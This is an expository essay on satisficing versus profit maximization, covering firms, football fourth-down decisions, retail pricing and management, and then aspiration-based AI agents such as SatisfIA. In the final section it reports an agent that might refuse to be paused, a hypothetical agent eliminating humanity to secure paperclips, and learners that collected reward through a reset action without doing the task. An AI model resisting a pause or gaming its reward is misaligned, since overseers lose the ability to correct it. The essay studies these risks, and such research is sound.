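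The collusive result is less impressive than it sounds because one of the six rules was to copy the rival's output, and Dixon and colleagues had decided in advance that two copiers would earn the full collusive profit. They also looked closely at 17 participants in two sessions. As Dixon's theory assumes, most responded more to how they compared with the average than to changes in their own profit. But the researchers found no support for the idea that these participants were the ones who moved toward collusion. The experiment shows that markets like these often become collusive, but not whether aspirations are the reason.

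### When does selection favor maximizers?

The starting point can also decide who survives, as the German economist Ulrich Witt argued in 1986. This could happen through economies of scale, for example. Suppose a large satisficer wastes 10 percent of its money, but its size cuts its costs by 20 percent. It will outgrow a small maximizer, although it would have lost to a maximizer of its own size. Blume and Easley exclude this case by assuming that a firm's return on an extra dollar doesn't rise as it invests more. In Dixon's model, if every firm starts at a profit of 16, they all earn the average and are satisfied, so nothing changes, but if even a small share of markets start at 18, all the other firms become dissatisfied.

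The case for Friedman's version is strongest in an industry with many small firms that sell the same product, use the same technology and reinvest similar shares of their income. Prices have to be steady enough that the best rule stays the best, and losses small enough that reserves hardly matter. The difference in returns has to be large, or the conditions have to last for centuries. At least one firm has to be maximizing already because, as Alchian stressed, the economy can select only from what firms have tried.

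When these conditions don't hold, maximizers can lose, but often to firms that don't have a fixed target either. Schaffer's aggressive firm tries to beat its rival and has no level of success at which it would stop. The firms in Dixon's model do stop when they are satisfied, but their aspiration levels rise with other firms' profits until they earn as much as collusion allows.

A fixed, limited aim gives a firm an advantage mainly when it limits what the owner takes out. The owner who spends only 2 percent of the proceeds outgrows a more profitable rival, and the one who pays herself a fixed $8 million a year can build up reserves that a maximizer would have paid out. But a firm whose manager is content with a low return on capital grows more slowly and has smaller reserves, so it needs a patent, loyal customers or weak competitors to survive.

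## How far do real firms depart from maximizing profit?

Models of selection show how a firm can survive without maximizing profit, but not how much profit real firms give up. Measuring that requires knowing how much the best choice would have earned, and outsiders rarely know enough about a business to work it out. Researchers have tried in a few cases where the decision was simple enough or the records were good enough.

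### Kicking on fourth down

In American football, the team with the ball has four plays, or downs, to gain ten yards. If it falls short after three, it usually kicks on the fourth, either sending the ball far downfield to the opponent (a punt) or trying to put it between the goalposts for three points (a field goal). It can also "go for it" and try to gain the remaining yards, but if it fails, the opponent gets the ball at that point on the field.

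The economist David Romer (2005), in *Do Firms Maximize?*, chose to study football teams' fourth-down decisions because teams seemed especially likely to make them well. The same situations recur, and every team can see what the others do. Coaches earned about $3 million a year on average, and more than a fifth of them left their jobs each year. The decision also affects a team's profit almost entirely through its chance of winning, so Romer could look for the choice that wins the most games.

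He used records of 732 games from 1998 to 2000, and only their first quarters, when teams don't yet have to play to the score or the clock. He first estimated what it is worth, in points, to have the ball at each place on the field:

*Vᵢ* = E[*P* + *BVⱼ*]

*Vᵢ* is the value of situation *i*, E means the average, and *P* is the net points the team scores before the next situation, *j*. *B* is 1 if the same team has the ball in *j* and −1 if the opponent does. A first down one yard from the opponent's goal line is worth 5.55 points, and one on a team's own 1-yard line is worth −1.6. After a score, the team has to kick the ball to its opponent, which lowers the value of the score by 0.6 points on average, so a touchdown is worth about 6.4 points and a field goal 2.4.

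Suppose a team faces fourth down two yards from the goal line. A field goal is almost certain to succeed and is worth 2.4 points. A touchdown is worth 6.4, and even a failed attempt is worth about 1.5, because the opponent starts right in front of its own goal line. If the probability of scoring is *p*, trying for the touchdown is better when 6.4*p* + 1.5(1 − *p*) is more than 2.4, or when *p* is above 18 percent. Romer estimated the actual probability at about 45 percent, using third-down plays because teams so rarely went for it on fourth down. Going for it would have raised the team's chance of winning by about 3 percentage points, but teams kicked all nine times they were in this position.

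Across the whole field, going for it was better on 1,068 fourth downs, but teams kicked on 959 of them, or 90 percent. They went for it on only nine of the 1,604 fourth downs where kicking was better. Yet each needless kick lost a team only about a third of a point on average. Romer roughly estimates that better decisions would raise a team's chance of winning a game by only 2.1 percentage points, or slightly more than one extra win every three seasons.

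Romer couldn't tell whether coaches disliked gambling with their chance of winning or had misjudged the odds. With one yard to go and 35 to 40 yards from the goal line, a team that punted had a 51 percent chance of winning. Going for it raised the chance to 57 percent if it succeeded and lowered it to 47 percent if it failed, for an average of 53.3 percent. A coach would be indifferent only if a loss in the chance of winning mattered to him about three times as much as an equal gain. Romer predicted that coaches who disliked the gamble would keep kicking, while those who had misjudged the odds would change as data and computing power improved.

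### How the habit changed

Teams' fourth-down decisions changed little for more than a decade. *Revisiting Romer* (Goff and Locke, 2019) generally confirmed the result for the 2002 to 2013 seasons. According to theScore's *Why NFL teams are making smarter fourth-down decisions*, teams with one or two yards to go went for it 32 percent of the time from 2000 to 2017 and 45 percent in 2018.

The rise has continued, as figures from the NFL (the professional league), Fox Sports and PFF's *Identifying the NFL’s most and least aggressive teams on fourth down* show. In the first row of the table, a "strong case" is one where going for it would raise the chance of winning by at least 2 percentage points.

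| Measure | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went for it when there was a strong case | 31% (2017) | 53% (2020) | NFL |
| Went for it with one yard to go | 42% (2014) | 71% (2024) | Fox Sports |
| Attempts per team in a season | 16.7 (2015) | 30.8 (2025) | PFF |

Punts per game also fell to a record low in 2025, but Fox Sports' *NFL's fourth-down revolution and new rules lead to record-low punts in 2025* attributes part of the drop to new kickoff rules and longer field goals. The first two rows are better evidence that coaches changed their decisions, because they compare similar situations.

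Most accounts credit the improvement in fourth-down decisions to statistical analysis and the example of the Philadelphia Eagles, who won the championship in the 2017 season. Their coach went for it 15 times when there was a strong case, seven more than any other coach. Teams also hired specialists. John Harbaugh, then coach of the Baltimore Ravens, had an analyst giving him the odds during games, and he went for it in 52 percent of strong cases in 2016 and 75 percent in 2019 and 2020. The Los Angeles Rams hired a game-management coordinator before the 2024 season. The team's article *Why Sean McVay has been more aggressive than ever on fourth downs* reports that the Rams went for it on 21.6 percent of all fourth downs that year and 32.5 percent the next. Harbaugh and McVay both came to go for it more often, so the league didn't improve only by replacing cautious coaches with bold ones.

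Some coaches may have adopted the strategy without doing the calculations. Dan Campbell's Detroit Lions made more fourth-down attempts than any other team from 2021 to 2025. Campbell said in October 2026 that he doesn't make a big study of fourth downs and goes by what he believes in (Smith, 2026, *Dan Campbell*). Imitation of the kind Alchian described would be enough to spread the strategy, because a coach can copy the Eagles without knowing why their strategy works.

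The change favors Romer's second explanation, that coaches had miscalculated, but doesn't prove it. Once many teams go for it, a coach who fails is less likely to lose his job, so even a coach who always knew the odds might now be bolder. Sandholtz, Wu and colleagues, in *Learning risk preferences in Markov decision processes*, describe the trend as a rise in coaches' tolerance for risk. They infer that tolerance by finding the attitude to risk that would make the coaches' decisions optimal. This method may not distinguish a coach who has learned the odds from one who no longer fears failing.

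Teams that make more attempts don't always make better decisions. The Seattle Seahawks made the fewest attempts from 2021 to 2025, but their choices matched PFF's model 79.8 percent of the time, the second-highest rate in the league. The Chicago Bears made almost twice as many attempts and matched it only 73.9 percent of the time. Some teams may now be going for it too often.

Baseball teams have recently faced a new decision of the same kind: when to challenge an umpire's ball or strike call, given a limited number of failed challenges. *Challenge or Pass?* (2026) calculates that the best policy would recover 0.536 runs per game for the two teams together, while actual decisions recovered 0.452, or 84 percent as many. Teams made 4.59 challenges per game, compared with 6.14 under the best policy. They won a larger share of their challenges than they would have under that policy because they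 passed up uncertain ones that were still worth trying. The loss comes to about seven runs per team over a 162-game season.

### One price for every store

Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow found a much more expensive practice in *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains* (2019). Most American food, drugstore and mass-merchandise chains charge nearly the same price for a product in all their stores, although customers' incomes and local competition vary widely. DellaVigna and Gentzkow measured how strongly sales at each store respond to price and used this to estimate the store's most profitable prices. They estimated that the median chain gives up $16 million in profit a year by not charging those prices.

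A chain can set prices quite far from the optimum without losing much profit. Suppose an item costs the chain $1, and a 1 percent rise in its price reduces sales by 2 percent in one store and 3 percent in another. The most profitable price is $2 in the first store and $1.50 in the second. If the chain charges $1.70 in both, it loses only about 3 percent of its profit on the item in the first store and 4 percent in the second. Managers would have trouble noticing such a loss in their accounts, even if it adds up to millions of dollars over a whole chain.

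People in the industry often attributed uniform prices to managers' inertia and to concern for the brand's image. If inertia is the reason, a chain could probably earn more by varying its prices, but uniform prices may already be sensible if charging more in some neighborhoods would anger customers. Differences in average prices between chains were broadly in line with what would maximize profit, so chains seem to respond to their customers as a whole but not store by store.

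Car-rental companies typically charge the same for an old car as for a new one of the same model, and they sell their cars early. Cars lose value fastest when they are new, so replacing them often is expensive. In *The Flat Rental Puzzle* (2010), Sungjin Cho and John Rust used one company's records to conclude that it should keep its cars longer and rent out the older ones at a discount. In a related study, they estimated that keeping cars about twice as long would raise the company's profits by between 6 percent and more than 140 percent, depending on the type of car.

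The company had reason to worry that customers would take the discount instead of renting a newer car at full price. It tried discounts on older cars at some locations, and the results supported Cho and Rust's prediction. The company was very profitable before the study, so it had no shortfall to prompt a search for a better policy. A satisficing firm would not search without such a shortfall, though the records don't show what profit the company's managers would have considered satisfactory.

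### Pricing a used car

Firms may lose no profit by satisficing when they set prices. In *Heuristic Pricing in an Uncertain Market* (2016), Florian Artinger and Gerd Gigerenzer combined online prices with interviews and found that 97 percent of used-car dealers followed a version of Simon's procedure. A dealer starts with a fairly high price, keeps it for a fixed period, and lowers it if the car hasn't sold. For example, a dealer who starts at $20,000 and cuts the price by 3 percent every four weeks asks $19,400 after four weeks and about $18,800 after eight.

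The asking price is an aspiration level that falls when the dealer fails to find a buyer. Dealers adjusted the starting price, the length of the interval and the size of the cut to local conditions, including the number of competitors, population density and average income. A dealer with many rivals nearby and the only dealer in a town have different chances of finding a buyer in the next month, so the same interval wouldn't suit both.

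The rule fits this market because a dealer doesn't know what buyers would pay for a particular car with its particular mileage and scratches. Each month without a sale is evidence that the price is too high, and the dealer can act on it without estimating a demand curve. An odd side effect is that when two nearly identical cars are on the same lot, the one that has been there longer is cheaper.

Artinger and Gigerenzer compared the dealers' pricing rule with a standard economic model in which dealers know how demand and competition work. The model described the overall spread of prices well, but it didn't predict the high starting prices, the long periods without a change or the price differences between nearly identical cars at the same dealer. They also found initial evidence that the rule can earn more than the model's strategy when demand is uncertain, so departing from the textbook calculation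 may not reduce a firm's profit. A seller who maximized profit while learning about demand might also lower prices in steps, so the pattern alone doesn't show that dealers aim for less than the maximum.

### Factories that could have been better run

Firms depart furthest from maximizing profit in their day-to-day management. In *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries* (2007), Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen report on interviews with managers at 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, France, Germany and the United Kingdom. The interviewers scored each firm from 1 to 5 on 18 practices, such as tracking performance and rewarding good work. Firms with higher scores were more productive, more profitable and more likely to survive. Bad management was more common where competition was weak, and in family firms that had passed control to the eldest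 son.

These comparisons can't show that better practices raise profit, because a profitable firm can more easily afford good managers. Bloom and four coauthors therefore ran an experiment with 17 Indian textile firms, reported in *Does Management Matter?* (2013). Consultants spent a month examining plants in every firm and recommended improvements from a list of 38 practices, including recording defects, maintaining machines and tracking stock. They then spent four more months helping a randomly chosen group of plants adopt the recommendations.

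Productivity in those plants rose by 17 percent in the first year. Bloom and colleagues estimated that each plant gained roughly $300,000 a year in profit, while the consulting would have cost about $250,000 at market rates. Within three years, the firms that got the extra help had opened more plants. The sample is small, but random assignment makes it unlikely that these firms would have improved as much without the help.

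The owners' main reasons for not adopting the practices were that they hadn't heard of them or didn't believe they would be profitable. Competition hadn't driven out the badly run firms because owners relied on close supervision, often by relatives, so a well-run firm couldn't easily expand and take its rivals' customers.

### Costs the researcher can't see

An economist who believes that firms maximize profit can always reply that the researcher has overlooked a cost. Romer tested several possible reasons why football teams kick so often on fourth down. If coaches kicked because they knew their own team was likely to fail, the attempts they did make should have gone much better than average, but the results of 1,338 actual fourth-down attempts were almost exactly what he had predicted from third-down plays. A failed attempt might demoralize the team, but teams did no worse than usual after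 very bad plays. Reluctance to risk points can't explain the kicks either, because teams that were behind and needed to take risks still went for it on only 596 of the 1,147 occasions when they should have.

Earlier estimates are also uncertain because the usual records round the distance a team needs, while a coach can see whether it is an inch or a full yard. *Big Ideas in Sports Analytics and Statistical Tools for their Investigation* (2023) describes a 2020 study by Lopez that used more precise tracking data. Lopez still found coaches too conservative, but concluded that earlier estimates may have exaggerated how conservative they were.

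The best choice is also less certain than a model's single estimate makes it look. Brill, Yurko and Wyner (2023), in *Analytics, have some humility*, point out that current models estimate the chance of winning from hundreds of thousands of plays but only about 4,100 games, and all the plays in a game share one result. They refitted such a model many times on resampled data to see how often its recommendation changed, and found far fewer clear decisions than analysts had thought. A coach who ignores a recommendation worth 1 or 2 percentage points may therefore not be making a mistake. This uncertainty matters less for Romer's clearest cases, such as the decision near the goal line, where the chance of success was more than twice what the team needed.

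The objection is harder to dismiss for the retail chains. A chain that charges different prices in every store has to pay people to set them, and some customers will compare prices and complain. DellaVigna and Gentzkow's $16 million is best read as the amount these costs would have to reach each year to justify uniform prices at the median chain.

A stronger test is to give a firm information and see whether its behavior changes. If the Indian owners had rejected the practices because of some hidden cost, five months of advice shouldn't have persuaded them to keep stock records. But the consultants also did some of the work of putting the practices in place, so they provided more than information.

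### How long do the gaps last?

When Bloom and three coauthors returned to the Indian firms nine years after the experiment, the original plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (2020) reports that managers had left and that directors lacked the time to keep the practices going. This suggests some of the practices had a continuing cost that first-year profits didn't fully reflect. The treated plants were still clearly better managed than the control plants, and practices had spread to other plants in the same firms.

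Football coaches took longer to change and haven't gone back. Romer cites evidence from 1978 that they were already too cautious, so the habit lasted about 40 years. It survived intense competition for jobs, probably because an extra win every three seasons is too little for an owner to notice among injuries, luck and the quality of the players. Coaches wanted to win as much in 1998 as they do now, but teams changed their strategy after analysts had worked out the odds and a champion had shown that the bolder approach could win.

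Romer notes that studies of tennis serves and soccer penalty kicks, by contrast, found no large departures from the best strategy. A tennis player who always serves to the same side soon loses points because the opponent notices, but opponents had no reason to punish a football team for punting too often.

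## Which findings carry over to artificial agents?

Some AI safety researchers want to build artificial agents (programs that choose actions to reach a goal) that stop when they have achieved enough. They worry that a powerful agent that maximizes a measured quantity will do harm whenever the measure leaves out something people care about. People and firms are the existing examples of agents with limited aims, so research on them may help predict whether an artificial agent's aims would stay limited. But several causes of rising aims, such as getting used to a salary or envying a neighbor, may not apply to a program.

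### Aiming for a range

SatisfIA, a project that Jobst Heitzig leads at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, designs agents that receive their goals as desired ranges, called aspirations. For example, an agent that manages the climate might have to keep global warming between zero and two degrees without reducing the world's GDP.

Like Simon's model, this design sets separate limits for separate quantities, with no common scale of value. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, give the example of buying ten apples or oranges for at most €1 each, which an agent can do without working out how many euros an orange is worth.

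SatisfIA's researchers reject satisficing, by which they mean pushing a quantity up to a set level and then stopping. They argue that this is still partial maximization of a measure that may be wrong. *Aspiration-based designs 2: Formal framework, basic algorithm* adds that an agent with a goal of "at least 20 apples" could still maximize, because 20,000 apples also meet the goal. A satisficer in Simon's sense would stop searching at the first acceptable option, but that option might be the one with 20,000 apples. SatisfIA's agents therefore aim for an exact value or a range with upper and lower limits.

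SatisfIA also changes what counts as success. Simon's chooser accepts an option only if every outcome it might lead to is satisfactory, whereas SatisfIA's agent has to get the right average. Suppose a household robot should bring home 2.5 apples on average. It can stay home, walk to the market, or take a bus that gets there before closing time two times in three. At the market it can buy one or two packs of three apples. The robot then proceeds as follows:

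1. Work out the lowest and highest average each action could lead to. These are 3 and 6 apples for walking, 2 and 4 for the bus, and 0 for staying home.
2. Give each action an aim as close to 2.5 as its range allows, which is 3 for walking, 2.5 for the bus and 0 for staying home.
3. Pick one action whose aim is 2.5 or more and one whose aim is 2.5 or less, and choose between them at random with probabilities that make the average 2.5.
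4. Carry out the chosen action and adjust the aim to the new situation.

If the robot picks walking and staying home in step 3, it walks with probability 5/6 and buys one pack. If it picks the bus and staying home, it always takes the bus. Its aim then rises to 3.75 apples if it reaches the market in time and falls to zero if it doesn't, so its average aim is still 2.5 apples.

The researchers proved that this procedure hits the target on average if the target is feasible and the agent's model of the world is correct. Dima and colleagues extended the guarantee to several quantities at once. But an agent can hit the target on average and still cause terrible outcomes. If told to restore the pre-industrial temperature, it could, in principle, randomize between causing an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The designers therefore add safety criteria, such as preferring actions with predictable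 results or actions similar to what people would do. These criteria are rules of thumb, and the proof doesn't cover how well they work.

*My lab's small AI safety agenda* (Heitzig, 2024) drew objections from readers, one of whom argued that the real danger is an agent whose goals differ from ours, whether or not it maximizes. Even an agent that wanted only a billion paperclips might eliminate humanity to be surer of getting them. Heitzig replied that users would ask for a probability of success well below 100 percent, so the agent would have no reason to seek certainty. His reply works for paperclips, but people want near certainty from an autopilot.

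Another reader argued that any competent agent must be maximizing something. Heitzig answered that one can always invent a function that a program's behavior maximizes, but that doesn't mean the program chose its actions by maximizing that function. He also thinks giving up maximization is necessary for safety but not sufficient.

SatisfIA's undated web page describes a team of about 15 part-time volunteers who are looking for funding. Heitzig and Potham (2026) take a different approach in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. They propose an agent that "softly" maximizes a measure of people's power, which depends on how many different goals each person could attain. The agent is more likely to take actions that score higher, but it doesn't always take the highest-scoring one.

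The measure gives little weight to extra power for people who already have a lot. In a simple version, two people who can each be sure of attaining either of two goals have a combined score of 0, and no increase in one person's power alone can raise it above 1. The agent could still raise the score by helping the other person, so no preset score counts as enough. An earlier paper on the idea, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), acknowledges that such an agent might sometimes refuse to let people pause it if refusing increased their overall power. Judging by these papers, Heitzig has moved away from limited aims.

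### What each cause would require

The table lists the main reasons why aims change or disappear in people and firms. Most of the comparisons with artificial agents are inferences from that research, not findings about machines.

| Cause in people and firms | What an artificial agent would need | Basis for the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Costly search | A search cost that affects when it stops | Inference, plus a related experiment |
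| Targets that follow results | A memory of results and an updating rule | Simulations |
| Comparison with peers | Others' results and a goal that refers to them | Inference |
| Fading satisfaction | No established counterpart | Inference |
| A principal who raises the target | Only that it follows instructions | Inference, plus a related experiment |
| Competition | Buyers or developers who prefer agents that achieve more | Inference |

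### When search is cheap

A program that can compare a thousand flights in a second has little reason to take the first decent one. If an agent lowers its threshold when searching takes more time or money, it will raise the threshold as computation gets faster and cheaper, even if nobody changes its goal. This assumes that the agent weighs the time and money a search takes, which some current systems do badly.

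In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested when seven language-model agents with a search tool stop searching. The agents could take up to eight actions to answer each question. In some conditions, the researchers replaced search results with unrelated paragraphs. They also asked the agent, in a separate copy of the conversation, whether each result was useful.

When the source failed throughout, agents called 97 to 100 percent of its results useless. But after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents gave an answer on at most 7 percent of questions. On the rest, they kept searching until they ran out of actions. They could often have answered from memory. When the surrounding software made Claude Haiku 4.5 answer at that point, it was right on 114 of 284 questions.

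This experiment tests what agents do after a fruitless search, not whether they stop once they have found something good enough. After such a search, Simon's chooser would lower the aspiration level, which here means settling for an answer from memory. The people in Baumann's ticket experiment lowered theirs by accepting higher prices at every step, but most of these agents did not.

Zhang and colleagues then told the agents how many actions they had. When the source had failed, the three smallest models gave most of their answers on the last action. With 16 actions instead of eight, they typically answered on the sixteenth, made about twice as many searches and were no more successful. They also did not stop sooner when each search lost them 0.05 points and a correct answer earned 1. If cheaper computation leads users to allow more searches, such agents could therefore search longer without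 any threshold rising.

The basic instructions left out the limit of eight actions and the rule that an unanswered question counted as wrong, so it was partly reasonable for the agents to keep searching. Four of the seven agents also used fairly small, freely available models. Claude Sonnet 5, a more capable model, was the only one whose stopping partly followed the evidence without prompting, so the problem may shrink as models improve.

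### Do language models settle for less?

An artificial agent might also have modest aims that nobody gave it. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha, 2025) compared three language models acting as sellers in auctions with people from an earlier experiment. Each model played 40 sellers for 60 rounds. In each round, a seller set a reserve price, the lowest she would accept, between 0 and 100. If the highest bid reached it, she received the second-highest bid or her reserve price, whichever was higher.

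| Seller | Average reserve price | Average profit per round |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.4 | 34.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.2 | 34.1 |
| GPT-4o | 16.1 | 33.0 |
| People | 27.3 | 32.8 |

The models charged less than people did, and GPT-4o made a sale in roughly 90 percent of rounds. Feng and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to put completing a sale ahead of maximizing profit. But the models also earned slightly more than people did, and Feng and colleagues conclude that the models behave in a rational, profit-maximizing way.

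The second description seems too generous. Profits this low suggest that the bids came from the lower of the study's two distributions. If so, the most profitable reserve price was about 42, regardless of the number of bidders, and it would have earned about 38 per round. A seller with no reserve price would have earned about 33, as much as GPT-4o did. When there was only one bidder, the item would have sold for nothing without a reserve price, and GPT-4o set an average reserve price of 2.

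The low prices aren't evidence of an aspiration level, though, because the study didn't test whether the models would have passed up a higher profit once they had earned enough. In a second task, the models had to order newspapers before knowing how many they could sell, and they ordered close to the most profitable quantity. They may have priced badly in the auctions because the best reserve price is hard to work out. All three models date from 2024 or early 2025, so newer ones may price differently.

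### Who or what moves the target?

Success can raise an agent's target only if the agent has a record of its results and a rule for setting a new target from them. A language model that starts every conversation afresh has no such record unless the software around it supplies one.

Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, study a learner that keeps a record of its past choices and rewards. It chooses repeatedly among options that give a reward of 1 or 0 with unknown probabilities. To score an option, it subtracts an aspiration level from the option's average reward, then multiplies the result by the share of past tries it gave that option. It chooses the option with the highest score.

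Suppose option A has paid off in 60 percent of 80 tries, and option B in 50 percent of 20 tries. Each option's score is its share of all tries multiplied by its success rate minus the aspiration level. With an aspiration level of 0.55, A scores 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 and B scores 0.2 × (−0.05) = −0.01, so the learner stays with A. With a level of 0.9, A scores −0.24 and B scores −0.08, so it tries B. The learner thus explores what it has rarely tried when it is dissatisfied, and otherwise sticks to what it knows.

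In simulations with eight options, Shinriki and colleagues set the aspiration level at 1, which no option could be expected to reach. The learner never settled on one option, and its losses compared with the best option kept growing. It did much better with a rule that set the level to either the original level or a figure calculated from the data, whichever was lower. Under this rule, the level can fall and recover but never rise above where it started. Firms' targets can climb past their results if the updating rule includes a positive constant, but this learner's level would do so only if someone programmed it to.

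SatisfIA's robot raises its aim after good luck, from 2.5 apples to 3.75 when the bus arrives on time, but the higher aim lasts only for that shopping trip. In another example, a household eats 21 apples a week and likes to keep five in reserve. If it has eight left, it sends the robot out for 18, and if it has two left, for 24. A good week therefore lowers the next week's aim, just as a student who is ahead on her reading can aim to read less the next week.

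Comparison with peers would raise an agent's aims if its goal referred to other agents' results. If a company told its trading program to beat the average of rival programs, the program's target would rise as their results improved, just as it does for firms that want to be in the top half of their industry. An agent whose goal is to get ten apples has no use for other agents' results, though its developers may compare it with rival products and then change the goal.

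A principal raising the target is probably the cause that carries over most easily, because the agent needs no ambition of its own. A manager whose sales program reaches 100 orders a week can raise the target to 120. The sellers in Feng and colleagues' study were cautious by default. Telling them to avoid risk barely changed their prices, but they set higher prices when told to seek risk.

Like the salespeople at the Chilean drinks company, an artificial agent would have a reason to hold back if its training rewarded its total score over many periods and it could predict that success would make later targets harder. SatisfIA's agent wouldn't, because it gains nothing from an easier target.

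### Needs that a program can reset

There is only weak evidence that people's satisfaction with a higher income wears off, and there is no established counterpart in artificial agents. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from numbers called rewards. A reward of 1 counts the same however many the program has already received, unless a designer sets it up otherwise. But designers can give a program needs that build up again after it meets them, as hunger does.

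In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested such needs in a simple computer game where the learner must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The learner had three needs, which it could relieve by seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. Each need started at 0.5, and the learner earned a reward for reducing the sum of their squares. It could therefore earn at most 3 × 0.5² = 0.75 per game from its needs, plus almost 1 for reaching the goal quickly. Other researchers have proposed bounded rewards of this kind as a safer target, because an agent has less to gain from extreme actions.

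The learner mastered the game in 71 of 80 training runs. After Metoyer added an action that reset all three needs to zero, the learner mastered the game in only 2 of 80. In a second game, its success fell from 20 of 20 runs to none.

The rewards didn't favor giving up the task. A learner that reset its needs once or twice and then went to the goal would have earned at least 1.46 after a small discount for delay, about twice what the failed learners earned. The failed learners acted almost at random rather than only pressing the reset. They were satisfied only in the sense that their needs stayed low, and they seem never to have learned the game. Metoyer suggests, without having tested it, that random behavior already collected nearly all the available relief, and that these frequent small rewards obscured the rare reward for reaching the goal.

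A penalty of 0.1 for each reset restored the learner's success in all 20 runs, although Metoyer had predicted that this penalty would be too small. A penalty of 0.01 restored success in only three runs.

Capping a reward is therefore different from limiting an agent's aim, because training still pushed this learner toward the highest total it could get and the cap limited only one part of that total. The experiment tested one learning method in two small games, so other methods might handle the reset better. But a designer who caps a reward also has to make sure that the agent can't collect the reward without doing the work.

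### Selection by buyers and developers

Competition removes firms with modest aims only under fairly strict conditions, but selection acts more directly on artificial agents. Developers decide which versions to keep and customers decide which to pay for, so limited aims could disappear even if no agent changes its aims.

Selection among artificial agents could work much faster than selection among firms, because a developer can copy a better program in minutes and drop the less profitable one.

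Whether buyers prefer agents that satisfice depends on what they measure. If they compare agents by profit or test scores, an agent that stops at a set level will look worse than one that continues. But a customer who wants ten apples has no reason to pay for an agent that brings 10,000. Heitzig argues that agents that don't maximize needn't be weak, because maximizing an imperfect measure tends to produce poor results by the standard people care about. If he is right, buyers who are harmed by those results should prefer agents with limited aims. Buyers may care less if the harm falls on someone else.

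Heitzig's plans in 2024 included designing agents that cooperate to punish maximizers, and studying populations that contain both kinds. Dima and colleagues' design has only one agent, so it can't show whether limited aims would survive competition.

### Is a machine's standard easier to fix?

If people settle for good enough because their information and computing power are limited, a machine with more of both has less reason to settle. This argument is strongest for well-defined problems, where more computation brings the agent closer to the best answer, and weaker under uncertainty. Like a dealer, a program that prices used cars has to work without knowing what the next buyer will pay, so it may also do well with a simple threshold. The argument doesn't apply to the house seller who only wants to pay off her debts, because her aim doesn't come from any limit on her thinking.

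A machine's target may also be easier to keep in place, because people can write it down and check it. Human targets are harder to observe, as the taxi studies showed. In SatisfIA's design, the target is a number that anyone with access to the program can read, and the proof gives the conditions under which the agent will meet it on average.

However, people can easily remove a limit that is easy to read. SatisfIA's robot first computes how to get the most and the fewest apples possible to determine which targets are feasible. The program therefore already contains a plan for maximizing, which an owner who wanted more apples could run.

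Giving a language model a written standard may not be enough to make it follow that standard. Zhang and colleagues told four models to answer after five useless results in a row. Two followed the rule only partly, and the other two answered early whatever they had found. When the software around the model enforced the rule, average success rose for all four and for a fifth model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which went from 50 to 60 percent. The agents also stopped at the same point when they had 16 actions instead of eight. For Claude Sonnet 5, success with a failed source rose from 40 to 51 percent, but its gain across all conditions was small and could have been due to chance.

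The enforced rule worked because its standard was outside the model, where a person could set it and the model couldn't override it, but someone still had to choose the right number. Zhang and colleagues set the limit at five, based on practice questions in which sources that recovered did so after at most three failures. If a source takes longer to recover, the rule can make the agent give up just before useful results arrive.
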